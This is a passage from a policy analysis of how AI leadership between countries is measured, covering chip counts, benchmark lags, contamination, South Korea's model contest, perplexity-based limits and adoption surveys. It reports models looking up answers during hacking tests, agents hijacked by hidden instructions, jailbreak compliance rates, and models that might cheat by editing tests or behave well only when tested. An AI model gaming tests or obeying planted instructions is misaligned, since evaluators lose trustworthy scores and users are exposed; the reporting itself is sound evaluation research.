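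The satellite study of Huawei's data centre suggests that the largest sites are hard to hide, but smaller ones are easier to conceal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, enough for about 120 machines the size of Isambard-AI. In 2024 and 2025, China's customs records showed $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia's showed only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but regulators can't use it to locate the servers.

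Even an accurate list would show only what each site could do, not how it is used. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading model developers. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses American chips unless it requires sellers to identify their customers, as banks must, or sets up something similar. Such a rule would improve oversight more than a more precise national total would, and a government could adopt it without owning any chips.

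## Test results: benchmarks as a measure of national position

Benchmark scores measure how good a country's models are. This is closer to what most governments mean by leadership than a chip count, which shows what a country could train, but results vary a great deal with the test. Between April and July 2026, evaluations placed the best Chinese models eight months behind the best American ones, four months behind, or in first place, depending on the model and who tested it.

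### From a model's score to a country's

Benchmarks test models built by companies, so comparing countries requires a way to turn company results into national ones. The simplest way is to compare each country's best model. A country's position then depends on one company's latest release, and a country with one excellent developer ranks as high as a country with ten.

Analysts can also convert the difference in scores into a time lag by finding the earliest American model that scored as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. A minister can grasp "eight months behind" more easily than a difference in test scores. But the lag measures only how much earlier an American model reached the same score, and China could need more or less time than that to reach the current American level.

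The number of notable models a country produces, one of GAO's suggested indicators, reflects the breadth of its industry better than benchmark results do. But somebody has to decide which models are notable, and a company that releases five middling models could add more to the count than a company that releases one excellent model.

The website Arena ranks models by votes. Users see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. Voters favour what they can judge quickly, such as whether a web page looks good, and few would notice a security flaw in its code.

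Claims about a country's position in AI can rest on one company's report of a single benchmark result. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) presented this as the latest Chinese bid for parity with the West. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that who is winning "depends on what you measure". It also complained that EU regulation holds Europe back and mentioned that no European models are near the top of the leaderboards, but a leaderboard can't show whether regulation, money or talent is responsible.

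### The gap between China and the United States

CAISI, the American institute, estimates the lag by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

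The formula gives each model a single ability score. CAISI weights hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, so a strength in one can hide a weakness in another, as in other composite indices.

Later estimates of the lag are lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's overall ability to that of a model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability to that of one released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on long attacks through simulated networks.

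| Measure | Chinese model | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, long attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5 | About 7 months |
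| Arena votes, front-end coding | Kimi K3, July 2026 | None; it came first | None |

The measures differ partly because Chinese models are better at some things than others, and partly because of who chose the tests. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks for its own report, while CAISI committed to a set before seeing the results. UK AISI also measured something slightly different, which was how far open-weight models (those anyone can download) trail closed ones. It had earlier estimated that gap at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to be narrowing.

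A few months' lag may matter more to the United States than to China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that US strategy depends on having the most capable models, while China's depends increasingly on getting cheaper, good-enough models into wide use.

### Leaked questions and unreliable answers

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can contaminate a benchmark without intending to cheat, because they train on huge amounts of web text, which includes discussions of public benchmarks.

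CAISI's defence is to keep some tests private. In one of these, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. The table compares PortBench results with results on five other tests.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
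| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% | 7 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

The large gaps on the two tests that aren't public are consistent with the idea that contamination inflates DeepSeek's scores. But the largest gap is on a public hacking test, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score there from only some of the tasks. Difficulty probably also explains much of the pattern. A test shows little difference between two models when both get almost everything right, so a government that wants to look close to the leader can cite easy tests.

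GLM-5.2 also did worse on PortBench than press coverage suggested. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the model could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, but it scored 42% on PortBench, against 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

Small choices in testing can affect a model's score as much as its country of origin does. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it included a short instruction that Z.ai recommends. Without the instruction, the scores were 5–10% lower, a larger difference than the gap between the two countries' models on most of those tests.

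Models can also look up answers online during a test. CAISI went through records of models attempting 40 hacking challenges and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had done this three times and OpenAI's o3 once. None of the Chinese models it checked had done so.

A model can earn a high score legitimately and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they solved every group when allowed several tries. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant correctly on every try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

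These failure rates are higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Even so, small error rates compound when a model works alone. If each step of a job succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step job succeeds only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

Which figure matters depends on how the model will be used. A hospital needs a model that is right every time, so a government promoting adoption should look at the lowest level of performance it can count on. An attacker, however, may need only one success. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Despite this American lead, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of success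 on each attempt would have about a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries.

### What American testers measured in Chinese models

CAISI published its first comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025, covering three models from DeepSeek and four from American companies. CAISI tested both ability and security, and the differences in security were much larger than those in ability.

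One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals), the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

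Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates" and said that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His announcement treated a security score as a measure of national leadership, which gives a government a reason to pay for security tests, at least while its own companies score higher.

CAISI has published several results that are awkward for American models, which an institute that only wanted to promote those models would hold back. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Attacks tailored to the model did succeed, but GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models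 did, though not as long as closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 did worse on misuse. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved building working attacks. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether, so even a good result would offer limited protection.

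Z.ai had published coding scores for GLM-5.2, but none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. Competition over benchmarks evidently gave it no reason to publish those. CAISI tested for all three, but it doesn't always do so. Its published findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro cover only capability and cost. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), working outside government, tested that model's safeguards in *Security Stress Test* and got past them almost every time.

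The security comparisons also need care because CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but tests American ones through the companies' services, with any extra filters the companies have added. CAISI warns that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results. Its setup is realistic for someone who downloads the model.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's government uses benchmark scores to help decide which companies in its contest among домestic AI models get chips. The goal is for these models to reach at least 95% of the benchmark performance of the world's leading models, according to Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model*.

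Five teams entered, and the science ministry eliminated two in January 2026. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Digital Today reported that Naver Cloud did well enough on the benchmarks, but its model failed the ministry's test of independence. A new team, Motif Technologies, joined for the second round in August.

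The ministry at first withheld the second-round scores because it thought that naming winners after the first round had given them more recognition than their scores justified, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). It released the scores after criticism. The figures below come from Kim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (2026).

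| Team | Global benchmark (25) | Korean benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best score on the global benchmark but was eliminated. The user evaluation, worth 25 points, was done by 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public. Without it, Motif would have come second and LG would have been eliminated instead. Motif objected that the users may have preferred famous brands. The ministry also had to answer suspicions that a team had trained for the test. It said the agency behind the global benchmark had found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated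 in Second Evaluation* (2026).

Safety counts, but very little. Two of the Korean benchmark's eight areas are safety and "social safety", which together would be worth 3.75 points out of 100 if all eight areas had equal weight. Safety could hardly have changed the result, because the whole Korean benchmark separated the best team from the worst by only 0.7 points, while Motif missed third place by 3.2. The ministry set a minimum standard for independence, but the published criteria include none for safety. Adding one would be easy and would give each team a strong reason to meet it, because the three remaining teams get about 1,000 advanced chips from the government.

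The contest could also help South Korea test the safety of models before release. By August 2026 the country's safety institute had tested 42 models, but none before release, and it had no legal channel for earlier testing, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). A ministry that hands out chips could ask for early access to models in return.

Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring of the contest because the Korean models were so far behind the frontier. A government that pursues the 95% goal harder would probably put more chips and engineers into fewer models, but the goal does not require it to put more into testing them.

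### Kimi K3 and the argument over approval

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which became the first Chinese model to top Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that visitors see. It ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded the next day. He wrote that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that "this is how you lose the AI race". He argued that other countries would not follow American rules, and preferred to deal with risks "in a targeted way".

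Anthropic had taken the opposite position about five weeks earlier. It proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. The argument for this power is that a dangerous model can do harm whichever country is ahead, and that a company in a close race is badly placed to judge its own product. Sacks attributed such controls partly to companies seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. Anthropic could afford compliance more easily than a start-up, and an AI investor could gain from lighter rules.

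Kimi K3's first place is weak evidence for Sacks's conclusion. The United States had no general approval requirement that July, so such a rule can't have caused it to lose the top spot. The ranking also covered only one skill. A week after the release, British and American testers reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. On 41 tasks that involved attacking part of the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models.

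The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs) may explain the gap. This is plausible because distillation can copy only what the better model produces, and American companies try to stop their models from producing attacks.

The lag also helps to show how much approval would reduce the American lead. In August the White House discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the riskiest closed models before release. If every American release slipped by the full 30 days, the United States would lose about one month of a lead that CAISI and UK AISI put at four to eight months. The loss could be smaller, since a company can finish other preparations during testing. But on a leaderboard where the lead is already zero, even a short delay would put an American company behind.

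Sacks's argument about what approval could achieve is stronger. American regulators could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights, which it planned to do on July 27, and the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. If a Chinese company gives away a comparable model four months later, blocking an American one keeps a dangerous ability scarce for only about four months. Defenders can do a lot in that time if testing shows them what to fix. But as the lag between American and Chinese models shrinks, a rule that binds only American companies takes away more of their lead and gives the public less time.

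### Turning a capability score into a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a capability score to decide when companies should hold back. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

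A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1, so the later model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.1 equally likely options. Because this small drop in loss accompanied a large change in ability, a limit based on loss would have to be precise.

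One advantage of perplexity is that OpenAI measures it on internal code kept out of training, which avoids contamination. Another is that it reflects better training methods as well as more chips. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to limits on compute, but was not sure it was exactly the right metric.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure loss on text prediction after the first stage of training. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the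 same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan used.

Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game, and expects that a limit on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Presumably this is because a model rewarded for results can learn to cheat, for example by editing the tests its program fails. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.8 at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check either figure, because the code is kept private to prevent contamination.

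In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (likely range 35% to 75%). A limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models, and companies under a limit would have a strong incentive to put more effort into improvements it didn't cover.

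Companies can boast about a lower loss when it is used as a leadership metric, but under a limit, a company that wants to keep going has a reason to report a higher one. It also has a reason to fund monitoring research, because it must reach the milestone to get permission to continue. No other use of capability scores, from lag estimates to leaderboards, gives developers such a direct reason to do safety work.

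Whether they would do it well depends on who decides they have reached the milestone. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's essays, while Kaplan's post proposes evaluators who work inside the companies. An agreement among American companies would also leave out Moonshot and Z.ai, so fear of losing the lead could limit how long anyone would wait.

### Does the rivalry pay for better testing?

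Rivalry with China has probably helped fund the science of evaluation in the United States. CAISI needed tests that no developer could have trained on, so it built PortBench, a private test of agent hijacking, and a system that automatically searches for the most effective attacks on each model. All three also work on American models. CAISI also cites its DeepSeek results in its general research on hijacking.

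NIST's list of the institute's publications includes guidance on evaluation statistics and incident response, as well as the tests of Chinese models. No public budget separates spending on the guidance from spending on the tests. The institute was testing models with its British counterpart before it had a mandate to compare countries, so evaluation research would have existed without the rivalry. But the rivalry gave an administration hostile to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad a reason to keep paying for it. The institute now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still lists assessing international competition among its duties.

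The skills carry over well to security and misuse, but less well to alignment. CAISI's published comparisons measure what models can do, what they refuse, how easily attackers can redirect them and, in 2025, whose political claims they repeat. They don't measure whether a model deceives its users or sabotages assigned work.

CAISI's research on cheating comes closest to alignment research. When GPT-5 looked up the answer to a hacking challenge, it got the points without doing the task, which is the kind of behaviour that alignment researchers try to prevent. CAISI had to look for cheating because it makes scores useless for comparing models, and found it by examining records of what the models did, which alignment researchers also need to do. However, somebody who only wants accurate scores has no reason to look for bad behaviour that leaves the scores unchanged. A model that behaved well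 only when it recognised a test would get full marks.

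## Surveys and usage data: adoption rates and market share

At the end of 2025, three careful surveys put AI adoption in the United States at 18%, 41% and 78%, even though counting the people and firms that use AI sounds simpler than testing models.

### One country, three adoption rates

Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, explains how three adoption figures, 18%, 41% and 78%, can all be right. The 18% is the share of firms that use AI, from a Census Bureau survey. The 41% is the share of the labour force that uses generative AI at work, from a survey of individuals. The 78% is the share of the labour force whose employers use AI, whether or not the workers do, from a survey of executives.

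Large firms probably account for much of the difference. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, and they use AI the most. Firm size has the same effect within a single survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms in the bureau's data used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

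Executives may also overstate their firms' AI use. Allen suggests that they may feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency, and a government adoption target would presumably add to that pressure.

The choice of definition can decide whether a country meets its target. China's directive, for example, aims to raise penetration above 70% by 2027 but doesn't define penetration. The United States would have met that target in 2025 according to the executives' survey, but would have been about a quarter of the way there according to the Census Bureau's. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, points out that the short deadline pushes Chinese institutions to start AI projects quickly. The deadline also gives provincial officials good reason to prefer a definition that puts their province close to the target already.

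### Two official surveys and a payments company

The EU's statistical office, Eurostat, surveys firms about AI adoption once a year, while the US Census Bureau surveys them every two weeks. Ramp, an American company whose customers use it to manage their spending, publishes a monthly estimate of adoption based on their payments.

| | Eurostat | US Census Bureau | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | EU firms with 10 or more employees, except in finance, farming and mining | American employers of any size, except farms | More than 85,000 American businesses that use Ramp |
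| What counts as adoption | Using an AI technology, such as software that analyses text | Using AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Paying for an AI product during the month |
| Latest figure | 20.0% (2025) | 25.0% (two weeks to November 1, 2026) | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| What it can miss | Use in very small firms | Use by staff that the person answering doesn't know about | Free tools and payments made elsewhere |

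In 2024, 13.5% of EU firms used AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), and national results suggest that the share will jump again. Germany's rate rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Finland's rose by 17 percentage points, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

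German firms appear to use AI more than American ones, though differences in the survey questions may well explain part of the gap. In the autumn of 2026, the American rate was 22% for firms with 10 to 19 employees and 34% for those with 100 to 249. Only American firms with at least 250 employees, at 41%, exceeded the German average for all firms with 10 or more. This would be surprising, since the United States makes most of the best models. But the German figure covers use in 2026, while the American survey covers only the previous two weeks, so a firm that uses AI once a quarter could easily be counted as a user in Germany and not in the United States.

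The American survey also has a low response rate, around 10% according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the survey's AI results. The survey still collected about 117,000 responses over one winter, so sampling error in the national figure is small. The larger risk is that firms that answer government surveys differ from those that don't.

Ramp's figure is higher mainly because of who its customers are, though it also measures payments rather than use. In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) notes that a company can pay for a subscription its staff rarely open, or rely on free tools that don't appear in payment data. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), apparently using Ramp's data, reported that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September. Taken literally, this would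 put American adoption at twice the rate the Census Bureau found.

### When the question changed

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". A law firm that used it only to screen job applicants could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the national rate went from about 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Adoption had grown by 3.9 percentage points over the previous year. At that pace, two months would have added less than one point, so nearly all of the rise probably came from the new wording.

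The change also affected some industries far more than others. Allen reports that the rate rose by 159% in manufacturing but 47% in professional services. Many manufacturers presumably used AI in the office rather than the factory.

The new wording gives a better estimate of how many firms use AI, but its results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an economist at the Bureau opposed the change because it would prevent the Bureau from tracking growth from 2023 to 2025. A government that had set an adoption target under the old question could have reported the survey's largest two-month increase even if no firm had changed its use of AI.

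In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, after an executive order renamed AI. Firms now say whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether the new wording would confuse them. It seems to have made little difference to the national rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But the share of firms that didn't know whether they used it rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). That share had been 10–11% in late 2025, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

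### Ding's argument for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known case for measuring adoption. In the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that national power depends less on inventing a major technology first than on spreading it throughout the economy.

Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry, change the balance of power by raising productivity slowly and broadly. The country that adapts to them best pulls ahead over decades. The more familiar explanation is that a country gains power by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits.

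The book tests these explanations on three industrial revolutions. In the first, which Britain led, Ding gives more weight to the spread of machinery than to the cotton industry. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, and Ding argues that the United States had been better at using computers across its economy.

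Adoption depends mainly on skills. A few brilliant scientists can invent a technology, but adapting it to thousands of factories and offices takes many ordinary engineers and a system to train them.

Three cases are a small sample, and AI could break the pattern. If a lead in AI compounds, the inventor could gain an advantage before anyone else could adapt. A country might also gain military power from a few applications without much effect on its wider economy. GAO's framework takes a middle position. The first firm to offer a new AI product may capture a large share of the market, but countries that mainly develop AI may miss the long-term benefits of using it.

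If Ding is right, governments should pay more attention to adoption than to patents or benchmark scores. But the usual adoption rates are an imperfect measure for this purpose, because they count any firm that uses AI at all. In Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, and their own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. In Bonney and colleagues' American data, 57% of the firms with AI used it in only one to three business functions.

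A government that followed Ding would do better to count hours of use, the number of business functions that use AI, or workers trained to adapt AI to their jobs. It would also examine where adoption lags, which a national average doesn't show. In the EU, the adoption gap between large and small firms grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025, according to the website AI World.

If Ding is right that national power comes from decades of diffusion, a month of safety testing before a release sets a country back very little. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, the American adoption rate rose by about 0.7 points a month. A 30-day test of one new model would therefore delay about 0.7 points of adoption even if it stopped all new adoption for that month. The actual loss would be smaller, because firms would keep adopting the models already on sale. A government that measured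 itself by diffusion would have less reason to fear testing delays than one that watched a leaderboard.

### Counting market share

Sriram Krishnan has proposed judging the AI race by market share, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). Companies that provide models know how many tokens they process because they usually charge by the token.

The main advantage of token counts over sales figures is that they reflect actual use. But different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a model that reasons at length before answering uses far more than one that answers straight away. An agent that rereads a large program at every step can use more tokens in an afternoon than an office full of people asking questions, so a few activities may dominate the total. Allen raises the possibility that a handful of uses, such as software engineering, account for enough tokens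 to justify the industry's investment.

Price differences can also let two governments each truthfully claim to be ahead, one by usage and the other by revenue. Suppose American models process 60 trillion tokens a month at $10 per million, and Chinese models process 90 trillion at $1 per million. The Chinese models have 60% of the tokens, but the American models have 87% of the revenue ($600 million against $90 million).

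The other common measures have their own gaps:

| Measure | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | How much people and programs use a model | Models on private machines; the value of each use |
| Chip sales | Who supplies the hardware | Which models run on the chips; resold and smuggled chips; chips that stand idle |
| Model downloads | Interest in open-weight models | Closed models; whether anybody uses the copy |

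Download counts are probably the easiest of these measures to misread. An automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a single download by a large company can serve millions of customers. Closed models, which include most of the best American ones, can't be downloaded, so download rankings favour countries that release more open models.

AI use in China is hard to count from abroad because much of it takes place in Chinese apps and on Chinese cloud services, which don't have to report comparable figures to outsiders. Some companies publish totals, but outsiders can't check what they include. Use of open-weight models is also hard to count. Once a bank in Brazil has copied a model onto its own machines, neither the developer nor any government can see how much the bank uses it. Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a count that covers only paid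 online services probably understates China's share.

A single use of AI can also involve products from several countries. An Indonesian app might run a Chinese model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre. Krishnan wants the world to use American chips, models and applications, but in this example the United States supplies only the chips. Calculating a single market share would require weighting each layer, which raises the same problems as a composite index.

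### Do people use what they trust?

The hope that an adoption target will lead governments to pay for testing depends on the claim that people hesitate to use AI they don't trust.

A European survey from October 2026 offers some support. Of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies (firms somewhat above medium size) it covered, 42% used AI or algorithmic management, which is software that helps managers with matters such as schedules and performance. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 49% did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. But a firm that wouldn't let AI choose whom to dismiss may still use it to answer customers. The 49% figure also isn't specific to firms that don't use AI, so it can't show that distrust kept any firm from using it.

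The same survey asked about barriers to wider use. The most common was high costs (50%), followed by legal uncertainty (49%) and lack of expertise (48%). Legal uncertainty is related to trust, but a firm can trust a product and still not know whether the law allows it.

Eurostat's figures on barriers to AI, such as the 53% of firms unsure of the legal consequences, cover only firms that had considered AI and decided against it. These were 11.1% of all firms in the survey, as BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* explains, so about 6% of all firms gave legal uncertainty as a reason and about 5% gave data protection. Roughly 69% neither used AI nor had considered it, and Eurostat didn't ask them why. Some may distrust AI so much that they never thought of using it, but many probably don't see a use for it.

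In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Both countries are subject to the AI Act and the same data protection law, so EU regulation, whether it reassures firms or burdens them, can't explain why one rate is eight times the other. Skills, wealth and the kinds of firms each country has are more likely reasons. Regulation could still raise or lower adoption across the EU, and national authorities may enforce the same law differently.

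The evidence lacks a comparison of similar firms or countries with and without some form of assurance, such as independent tests or certificates. The EU could provide one. Its member states are designating their AI Act authorities at different times, so researchers could check whether adoption grows faster after a country gets a working authority. If it did, a ministry with an adoption target would have a much better argument for hiring inspectors.

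Euronews (2026) reports that EU policymakers are trying to simplify the rules to ease the burden on firms. An adoption target gives a government a reason to remove whatever slows adoption, which can include safety rules.

### What a customer won't pay for

Even if trust matters to buyers, they reward only the safety that benefits them. A company will pay for a model that rarely makes mistakes, keeps its data private and doesn't cost too much, but it has much less reason to pay to prevent harm to other people.

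Suppose a firm is deciding whether to spend $50,000 on testing an AI agent before using it. Testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. A failure would cost the firm $1 million and other people $20 million. The expected benefits of testing are

for the firm: 1% × $1 million = $10,000

for everyone: 1% × $21 million = $210,000

Testing is well worth it for society but not for the firm, so the firm would rationally adopt the agent without it. An adoption target doesn't change this calculation, but liability law can. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, spending $50,000 on testing would save it $210,000. The trust argument therefore works much better in a country where the people who cause AI harms have to pay for them.

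Liability would help less with harms that are rare, delayed or hard to trace. Customers can be happy for years with a model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances. If a catastrophe caused more damage than the responsible company could pay for, the prospect of a lawsuit would have little effect on the company.

Adoption rates from surveys of individuals also include people who use AI that nobody has checked. Allen notes that early surveys of generative AI at work found a fair number of employees using it without the knowledge or approval of their managers or IT departments. They evidently found the tools useful enough not to wait for a security review.

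A deadline makes this worse. A South Korean agency that hasn't adopted AI by late 2029 can still count towards the country's 2030 public-sector target by buying a product quickly, whereas an agency that spends six months testing one might miss the deadline. Ramp's measure would count the agency as soon as it paid, and the Census Bureau's would count it as soon as anyone there used the product. Neither would record whether anyone had tested the product.

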